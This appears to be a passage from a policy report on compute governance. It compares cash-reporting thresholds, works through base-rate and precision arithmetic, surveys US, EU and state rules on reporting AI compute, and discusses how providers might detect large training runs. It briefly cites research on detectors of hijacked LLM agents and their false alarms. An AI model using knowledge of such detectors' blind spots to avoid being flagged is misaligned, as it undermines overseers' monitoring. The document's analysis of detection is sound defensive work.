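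An estimated 76% of agencies told GAO that raising the threshold would harm their work, and 52% said lowering it would help. Of the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed, six suggested a threshold between $15,000 and $30,000, and two wanted $100,000 or more. Seven said replacing currency reports entirely with suspicion reports would relieve them the most, but an estimated 75% of law enforcement agencies thought this change would hurt their own work.

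After studying which reports investigators rarely access, GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold or exempting more customers. FinCEN agreed. The tax investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work, and GAO's access figures give some support to that objection, at least for an increase to $72,880.

Exempting customers by type looks more promising than raising the threshold alone. Investigators accessed 9.1% of the reports that money transmitters, check cashers and similar businesses filed in fiscal years 2019–2023, compared with 3.6% of those from banks and credit unions. In the ten-year data, they accessed only 3.5% of reports involving restaurants and bars and 3.7% of those involving petrol stations. The type of filer or customer predicts whether investigators will access a report about as well as a sevenfold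 increase in the amount does.

### A narrower rule for property

FinCEN has also tried a rule that combines transaction size with other warning signs. Starting in 2016 with Manhattan and Miami, it ordered title insurers, which insure buyers against defects in ownership, to report when a company or similar legal entity bought an expensive home in a listed area without a bank loan. The insurer had to name the people who owned the buyer.

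Buying a home without a loan avoids a lender's checks, and buying it through a company can hide the owner. Both practices are common and legal, but together they offer a convenient way to launder money. In 2017, FinCEN announced that about 30% of the purchases reported under the orders involved an owner or representative who was already the subject of a suspicious activity report.

The 30% is far higher than any of the yields for currency reports, but it measures something different. A match means that a bank once found the person suspicious, and most suspicion reports lead to no known inquiry. Wealthy people who own companies also have more bank accounts and larger transactions, so they may attract more suspicion reports than average even if they are honest. A useful comparison would be the match rate among buyers of similar homes who took out a mortgage, but the 30% was given without one.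 Still, the match gave investigators a second, independent reason to look at the same person, which a size threshold alone does not.

### Plans to raise the thresholds

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to review the dollar thresholds and report by January 2022, but the Treasury had not done so by July 2024. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on compliance programmes does not cover changes to either kind of report, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). The Treasury was still considering higher thresholds in September 2026.

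The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would raise the threshold for currency reports to $30,000 and the usual minimum for suspicion reports to $10,000. Based on the ten-year figures above, the new currency threshold would remove about 79% of currency reports, including 74% of those that investigators accessed.

In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that banks keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, down from $3,000. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they withdrew the proposal, effective November 9, 2026. FinCEN also ended a related proposal on the identifying details that must accompany a transfer, and both thresholds stay at $3,000.

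## Why are most flagged transactions innocent when misuse is rare?

None of the studies of bank reports measured precision, but a test's error rates and an assumed base rate are enough to calculate its precision. The same calculation gives how many mistakes a test can make before its wrong flags outnumber its right ones.

### Counting the flags

Suppose compute providers handle 100,000 transactions in a year and 100 of them involve misuse, a base rate of 0.1%. A test flags 90% of the misuse and 5% of the honest transactions. These figures are invented for illustration.

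| | Misuse | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 flagged transactions, 90 are misuse, a precision of 1.8%. An official who investigated every flag would clear about 55 honest customers for each case of misuse.

The general formula follows from the same counts. Let s be the sensitivity, b the base rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N transactions, bN involve misuse, and the test flags sbN of those. The other (1 − b)N are honest, and the test flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N:

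precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

The number of transactions therefore affects the workload but not the precision. Higher sensitivity would improve precision only slightly, from 1.8% to 2.0% if the test caught all 100 cases instead of 90. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1%, however, would leave about 100 false flags beside the 90 true ones and raise precision to about 47%.

Half the flags are right when sb equals f(1 − b). For a rare event and a fairly sensitive test, the false-positive rate therefore has to be about as low as the base rate. In the illustration, the false-positive rate has to be 0.09%, or about one in 1,100 honest transactions. If misuse were ten times rarer, the false-positive rate would have to be about ten times lower for half the flags to be right.

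Real detectors also differ mainly in their false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%. The first has a precision of 57%, and the second has a precision of 13% because its false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

### What a size threshold adds

A size threshold with no further test flags every transaction above it, so s = f = 1 in the formula and precision equals b, the base rate among those transactions. That rate can differ from the overall base rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 transactions exceed the threshold, and they include 20 of the 100 cases of misuse. Then 2% of the reports concern misuse, twenty times the overall rate, while 80 cases go unreported. If misuse is no more common among large purchases than small ones, the 1,000 reports will contain about one case. Size only weakly predicted which cash reports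 investigators opened, so a compute threshold needs a reason to expect misuse to be concentrated among large purchases.

A threshold can also leave the next test with customers who are harder to tell apart. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over, and finds that several of them flag harmless cases more often when those cases resemble attacks. Honest customers who rent thousands of chips may likewise look more like misusers than the average customer does. A false-positive rate measured on all customers could then understate the rate for those above the threshold.

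### Adding a second test

Banks review their alerts before reporting them, and a provider or agency could do the same with compute reports. The effect of this review is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of misuse cases for each honest one. In the illustration, the odds start at 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999.

A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, s/f, which is how many times more likely the test is to flag misuse than an honest transaction. Here the ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so the odds of misuse after one flag are 18 to 999, which again gives a precision of 1.8%.

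If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, another flag multiplies the odds by 18 again. The odds become 324 to 999, a precision of about 24%. The second test keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. A third such test would raise precision to 85%, but all three would flag only 73 of the original 100 cases.

Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, reverses this calculation to find how many positive results a doctor needs to reach a given level of confidence. In the illustration, reaching at least even odds takes three positive results, because 3 is the smallest whole number n for which 18 to the power n is at least 999.

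A single test would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to do the same. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this reasoning to tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violent crimes before trial. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

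Medical screening shows how a second test can reduce false positives. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated screening 100,000 people for COVID-19, 50 of whom were infected. A rapid test alone detected 35 of the infections and wrongly flagged 2,999 healthy people. When everyone who tested positive also took a laboratory test, false positives fell to 60 and true positives to 32. Precision rose from about 1% to about 35%, and the laboratory processed only 3,034 samples instead of 100,000. However, the second test missed three infections that the first had detected. The main simulation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, and this assumption is the weakest point in applying the method to compute.

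### When tests make the same mistakes

A start-up that has just raised money might rent fifty times as many chips as it did the month before, and software flags the jump. An analyst then looks at the same billing history and also finds it suspicious. The analyst's opinion adds little evidence of misuse, because it is probably based on the same jump that triggered the flag.

*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, notes that tests built on similar principles tend to be wrong together more often. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives a formula that accounts for this. The share of healthy animals that test positive on both tests is the product of the two false-positive rates, plus a covariance term if the tests are correlated. This term measures how far the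 errors coincide.

In the compute illustration, if the second test flags 25% of the honest customers whom the first test flagged, rather than 5%, false flags rise from 250 to about 1,250 and precision falls from 24% to about 6%. If the second test repeats every mistake of the first, precision stays at 1.8%. When the tests agree more often on guilty customers, the second test loses fewer true flags, but this saves at most nine.

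Balayla therefore prefers following up with a different test over repeating the first one. For a large chip rental, that might mean verifying who owns the customer or comparing the rental with a list of declared training runs, rather than asking another analyst to read the invoices.

Long lists of warning signs also cause innocent people to be flagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that checks people against 1,000 signs and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each sign, and so matches five on average. Because any 15 signs count, some innocent people reach the threshold by chance, though matching 15 signs chosen in advance would be practically impossible. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

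This false-positive rate, about 0.02%, is low enough if one person in 1,000 is a real target, but far too high if there is only one target in the whole city. The rate would also rise sharply if the system's operators doubled the list to 2,000 signs and still required only 15 matches. The same calculation would then give a false-positive rate of about 8%, or more than 80,000 innocent people.

False flags may also fall more heavily on some innocent people than on others. Pollanen's 2026 paper illustrates this with a simplified model of two groups that offend at the same rate, 3%, though the police watch one more closely. Each of ten risk markers appears in the records of 35% of innocent people in the closely watched group and 15% of those in the other. Under the same scoring rule, 11% of the people flagged in the closely watched group are offenders, compared with 64% in the other. These figures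 are calculated, not measured, but honest compute customers could face a similar disparity if their provider keeps unusually detailed records or if officials watch companies from their country more closely.

### Moving the cut-off

A detector's cut-off is the score at which it flags a transaction. The next table, again with invented figures, shows how moving the cut-off might change the results for the same 100,000 transactions.

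| Cut-off | Misuse caught, of 100 | Honest transactions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| Low | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| High | 60 | 500 | 11% |
| Very high | 30 | 50 | 38% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the balance between missed misuse and false alarms changes with the cut-off. A seller could truthfully quote the 99% sensitivity from the top row or the 38% precision from the bottom row, so the two measures can be compared only if they come from the same cut-off.

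Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all cut-offs in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen target case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because it compares one case of each kind, it doesn't depend on how rare the targets are. One detector of hijacked agents in the study mentioned above has an AUC of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When 2% of cases are attacks and the cut-off is set to catch about 80% of them, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

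Converting the scores into more realistic probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Pollanen shows in the paper on courts that any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the same choice of cut-offs, with the same likelihood ratios. Rescaling may at least show the user more accurately how weak a flag is.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a test classifies correctly, is even less informative for rare events. The test in the first table correctly classifies 94,995 of the 100,000 transactions, an accuracy of 95%. A provider that never flagged any transactions would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

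Meteorologists argued in 1884 about how to judge forecasts of rare events. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a district would have a tornado in the next several hours, and 96.6% of them were correct. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and he missed another 23 (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

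Finley's forecasts were still much better than always predicting "no tornado". Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases, so his warnings were right about 15 times as often as random ones would have been. Accuracy didn't reflect this because it mostly counted cases without a tornado.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusions

Computer security faced a similar problem. In 2000, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limited how useful an intrusion detector could be. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a positive result without considering how rare the thing being detected is.

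Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. That gives a base rate of 20 in a million. He then applied the precision formula:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 2% |

Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the last row means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One security officer might manage to check that many, but Axelsson worried that the officer would soon stop checking. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on research about operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

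He compared his target of one false alarm per 100,000 events with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the target. The best detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to it, though he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. A compute rule could similarly check customers against a blacklist or look for unusual purchases, and looking for unusual purchases is likely to produce more false alarms.

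Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate, treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect, and fixed the unit of analysis at ten records. The choice of unit matters a great deal for compute. Suppose a monitor checks a 90-day rental every hour and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check. If the errors are independent, it will flag about 88% of honest customers at least once in the 2,160 checks.

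The problem has persisted even as the software has changed. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still lacked a clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

### When low precision is good enough

The test in the first table is useful despite its precision of 1.8%, because it narrows the search from 100,000 transactions to 5,085 while keeping 90 of the 100 cases of misuse. Officials who picked transactions at random would have to check about 90,000 to find as many. Among unflagged transactions, about one in 9,500 involves misuse, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

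Doctors accept low precision on purpose. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, generally recommends an urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. At exactly 3%, about 32 patients without cancer have urgent tests for each patient with it. Few recommendations in the previous guideline applied to risks below 5%. NICE lowered the threshold to improve diagnosis, after considering the expense and clinical drawbacks, and set an even lower one for children. In practice, about 6% of urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025).

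The acceptable precision depends on what happens after a flag. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* recommends prioritizing sensitivity for severe, highly contagious diseases that need immediate action, and certainty where treatment can wait or has serious side effects. Pollanen uses 50% as a benchmark because a flag may help put somebody in jail, and does not extend the argument to milder interventions. For compute, asking for ownership documents is more like a blood test, while cutting off a customer's chips halfway through a training run is more like detention. Where to set the threshold therefore depends on how much harm a false flag would do and how much harm missed misuse would do.

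The comparison with medicine is imperfect because follow-up checks on compute reports may be less reliable. Urgent tests usually give a patient a fairly reliable answer, but an official following up a compute report may see only invoices and company records, which can reveal a false name more easily than a harmful model. Checking 5,085 customers is worthwhile only if the check can distinguish the 90 misusers from the rest.

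## Which compute purchases have governments asked firms to report?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who rent enough compute to train a very large AI model. This is the closest US proposal to a currency report for compute, but Commerce does not appear to have finalised it. The rules in force in December 2026 mostly require developers to report on themselves, or chip exporters to apply for licences.

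### Customer checks for cloud providers

American cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities in 2023, when Egan and Heim proposed requiring such checks. The checks would begin at about the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Few customers would reach that threshold, and those that did could afford the cost of the paperwork.

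Many large customers state the total compute they want when they sign a contract, but others add chips over time. The provider would keep a running total from its billing records and start its checks before a customer reached the threshold. The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation and identify its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also explain in general terms what the compute was for and whether it planned to sublet any. The provider would check these answers against government registries, then watch for changes, for example if a customer had said it would only run models but seemed to be training one.

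The provider would have to report "high-risk" customers. The suggested signs of one include blacklisting, unexplained funding, board members with significant ties to a country of concern, managers affiliated with that country's research institutions, and large flows of data to or from it. These signs describe the customer rather than the model it is training, so a medical start-up whose chief scientist also works at a Chinese university could match one without doing anything wrong.

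Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. The compute used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. Better algorithms might justify a lower threshold, because developers could build equally capable models with less compute, while better defences against AI misuse might justify a higher one.

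### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 told Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster. It separately told Commerce to propose a reporting rule for cloud providers. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), the order set thresholds for the first two groups until Commerce chose its own:

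- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA:** more than 10^23 operations.
- **Clusters:** a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. A cluster that size would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at top speed.

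The chemistry company in the earlier hypothetical would have been well below both main thresholds. Its 4,000 H100s have about 4% of the speed that triggers reporting, and running at top speed for 90 days, they could perform less than a third of 10^26 operations. But if the company trained mainly on protein sequences, the model's 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be at least 30 times the biological threshold.

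The order required developers to describe their current and planned training, say who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and explain how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made it easier to develop biological weapons. Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

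### Foreign customers of cloud providers

On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, published its proposed rule for cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws or spreading disinformation. The Bureau planned to publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of compute, and any model that met them would count, so providers would not have to judge the danger themselves. Until then, the executive order's definition covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and a cluster as fast as the one described above.

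Under those interim figures, a provider would have had to report a French company that trained a model on 110,000 H100s for a month, which would use about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of the chips' top speed. The provider would not have had to report a Texan company for the same run, though the Texan company might have had to report itself as a developer.

The provider had to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it, the same deadline banks have for currency reports. Signing a contract could count as the transaction, so officials might learn of a 90-day run in its first weeks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services had 15 days to report a transaction to their American supplier, which had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

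The proposal defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly likely. Officials could infer this awareness if a firm deliberately ignored the facts, so a provider could not avoid reporting that way. In one of the Bureau's examples, an American cloud company must report an investment in a foreign start-up, made partly in computing credits, because it has reason to believe the start-up will use the credits to train a large model. In another, an American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and its duty to report begins when later changes to the training bring the model within the definition.

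The report would include the names of the customer and its ultimate owners, payment details, and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would also include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. The Bureau also wanted to know about thefts of model weights in the previous four years, which a provider could probably learn only by asking the customer.

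The proposal also required identity checks regardless of purchase size. Providers would collect basic details from every customer and verify the identity of foreign customers, even those renting a single ordinary server. The Bureau asked for comments on whether providers should report "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious activity, in addition to submitting the threshold report.

A provider that broke the proposed rule could face a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Egan and Heim's account of the cash-reporting law suggests that enforcement affects compliance. Regulators did not enforce that law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

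Some people who responded to an earlier notice about identity checks had told Commerce that malicious users were savvy enough to evade the checks. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the checks despite their limitations, but urged the Bureau to delay the AI reports until allies agreed to adopt matching rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer could avoid a report by renting from a provider in another country.

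### Developers and cluster owners

Commerce first collected reports from developers under the order through a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed replacing this one-off survey with quarterly reports.

The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models and planned a separate survey for biological ones. It also kept the computing-speed threshold for clusters, but raised the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. A company would have to notify the Bureau of any such training run or cluster it planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. In each of the seven quarters after it reported, a company with nothing new to report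 would have to confirm that.

The Bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first and estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company if 15 companies report, while a currency report takes minutes.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that supply the military. The Bureau wanted to know which companies could build advanced models for defence, how secure those models were, and how adversaries might use them. It therefore mainly proposed a register. A cloud provider with a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster, but the rule did not specifically require the provider to say who was renting it.

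On January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalised either proposal, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had told Commerce to collect such information. The Defense Production Act still allows the government to collect it. The identity checks in the cloud proposal rest on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. Commerce does not seem to have finalised or formally withdrawn the cloud proposal.

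Trump's June 2026 AI order relies on voluntary cooperation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release and explicitly rules out licensing requirements. The order does not ask developers to report the compute used to train those models.

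### Limits on chip sales

Export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. For most countries outside a small group of close allies, it set a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's limit.

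These limits never had much effect. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce announced in May 2025, just before most firms had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, and Commerce formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a second rule that the Biden administration published a day after the first. It added reporting requirements for companies that manufacture and package advanced chips, and a form for vetting their customers. Those customers design chips rather than rent them, so the suppliers' reports come at a much earlier stage than a cloud rental. The rule is still in place, with some changes in November 2026.

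Guidance from May 2025 listed warning signs that buyers might be diverting chips to China, such as a buyer with no record of receiving advanced chips before the October 2022 export controls, or a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power, cooling or space to run them. The guidance was meant to help exporters decide whether to go ahead with a sale or seek a licence, and did not set a size at which they had to report a sale. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* described Commerce's actions that month as a sharper focus on enforcement, and advised companies to check who would ultimately use their chips.

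Commerce later drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. It withdrew the draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

### The 2026 rule on remote access

The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a much lower threshold than Biden's order, but only for customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another of the restricted countries. The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides such a customer with more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives that as about 750 H100s, which is less than 1% of the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

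The chemistry company's 4,000 H100s come to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. If the company had a Chinese parent and rented the chips from a data centre in Malaysia, they would need a licence, but with a German parent they would not need one on these grounds. Because the threshold measures computing speed, regulators don't have to choose a time window, but a week-long experiment counts the same as a year-long training run.

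The rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid it simply by spreading work across several of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

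Data centres must share information about their customers mainly with their chip suppliers rather than the government. An exporter must keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether any customers have owners in the restricted countries. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres already providing access above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

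One part of the rule does require regular reports. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the shipment is reported. Law firms disagree about who must report. Morrison Foerster says it is the company exporting or transferring the chips, while Katten says it is the recipient, which must report every month.

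It is also unclear whether Commerce has the authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had pushed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Nvidia has set its own limit and will not sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

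### Tracking chips and rewarding tips

Congress may soon require exporters to keep track of chips after a sale. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add several chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would further limit remote access by Chinese AI companies.

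Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In the same week, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can show US auditors where its chips are. Location data could show that a chip had moved from Singapore to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting it in Singapore.

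A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay for tips about smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes rewards of 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Commerce would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Individuals would report their suspicions voluntarily, with no minimum size.

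Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could help officials spot a data centre with more chips than it has declared, but they would not identify its customers.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main laws on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. The notice covers the model, and the company that rented out the chips does not have to file anything.

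California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, among other duties, but passing the threshold does not itself require a report about the training run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In Congress, a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act would set minimum federal safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least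 as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

The White House also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29, 2026. The deadlines it has announced under the accord concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls, not compute purchases.

Of the rules listed below, only the January 2024 proposal would have required compute providers to report customers to a government for renting a large amount of compute. None of the listed rules in force in December 2026 requires this. The EU, California and New York laws require developers to report on themselves.

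| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, January 2024 | Cloud provider, about a foreign customer | A large training run, initially above 10^26 operations | Commerce | 15 days | Apparently never finalised |
| US developer proposal, September 2024 | Developer or cluster owner, about itself | 10^26 operations, or a cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second | Commerce | Every quarter | Underlying order revoked in January 2025 |
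| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporter applies for a licence | Exports of advanced chips, with national limits | Commerce | Before export | Rescinded in November 2026 |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Exporter or data centre applies for a licence | More than 12 million TPP for a company from a restricted country | Commerce | Before supply, or within 90 days for existing services | In force |
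| Exemption for five countries in the same rule | Exporter or recipient | Advanced chips for a US-headquartered company | Commerce | Monthly, according to Katten | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developer, about itself | A model above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developer, about itself | A safety incident, if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations | State emergency office | 15 days | In force |
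| New York RAISE Act | Large developer, about itself | A safety incident involving a model above 10^26 operations | State of New York | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

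## How accurately can a provider recognise a large training run?

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that caught 98.9% of AI training in tests and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. But if only 1% of the work it checked were training, about three in four of its flags would be wrong.

A provider would need such a detector under any rule that, like the January 2024 cloud proposal, applies to training rather than to rentals above a certain size.

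### What the provider can see

A provider knows which chips and hours it bills for and how the network connects the chips, without reading the customer's code or data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, providers also record power draw and the traffic between machines. Some track how busy each chip is and how quickly it moves data in and out of memory, mainly to find faults and improve their service.

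These records can suggest what a customer is doing. Suppose the chemistry company in the earlier example asks for a fast network linking all 4,000 of its chips. A customer running thousands of small, separate jobs would have little use for such a network. If the chips then exchange data in a steady rhythm for weeks and send almost none to the internet, the company is probably training a large model. A chatbot service would instead send out answers constantly and get busier when its users are awake.

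### What billing records can prove

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's chips performed. The simplest method, Egan and Heim's, converts chip-hours into FLOP. For the chemistry company's 90 days, it gave an upper limit of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A provider can rule out a customer whose upper limit is below the reporting threshold. The chemistry company's upper limit is less than a third of 10^26 operations, so its provider would not need to look any further if the threshold were 10^26.

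Billing is much weaker evidence that a customer did pass a threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the company would get the same bill whether it trained one model above it, trained thirty models of 10^24 FLOP each, ran a finished model for three months, or left the chips idle because it couldn't hire enough engineers.

Even the upper limit depends on an assumption about number formats. An A100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*), so a provider that assumed the wrong format could be wrong by a factor of two. Kimpson and colleagues also found that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on the amount of computation, because the energy an operation takes varies with the format, the data and the chip's voltage.

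Counters built into the chips can give a better estimate because they record the work the chips actually do. But even a perfect count of operations would not show whether those operations were used to train a model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic analysis in which RAND, an American research organisation, recommends combining compute-based detection with other measures, such as identity checks. RAND also suggests measuring the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, an operation AI models perform constantly. This may help to distinguish AI from other computing, but it is probably less useful for distinguishing training from running a finished model, because both consist largely of the same arithmetic.

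### Recognising the workload

Workload classification means inferring what chips are doing from signals such as power draw. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster have reached 95% accuracy on AI jobs from ten types of model. However, researchers mostly ran the jobs in such datasets themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the data were probably tidier than a cloud provider's. An error rate of 5% is also high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

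Power draw alone looked less promising. BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Climate simulations and molecular or financial modelling can also use a lot of power for days on end. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study as of April 2026 had measured how often attempts to detect training from power draw produced false alarms. Three studies published between June and October have started to measure this.

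### Readings from inside the chip

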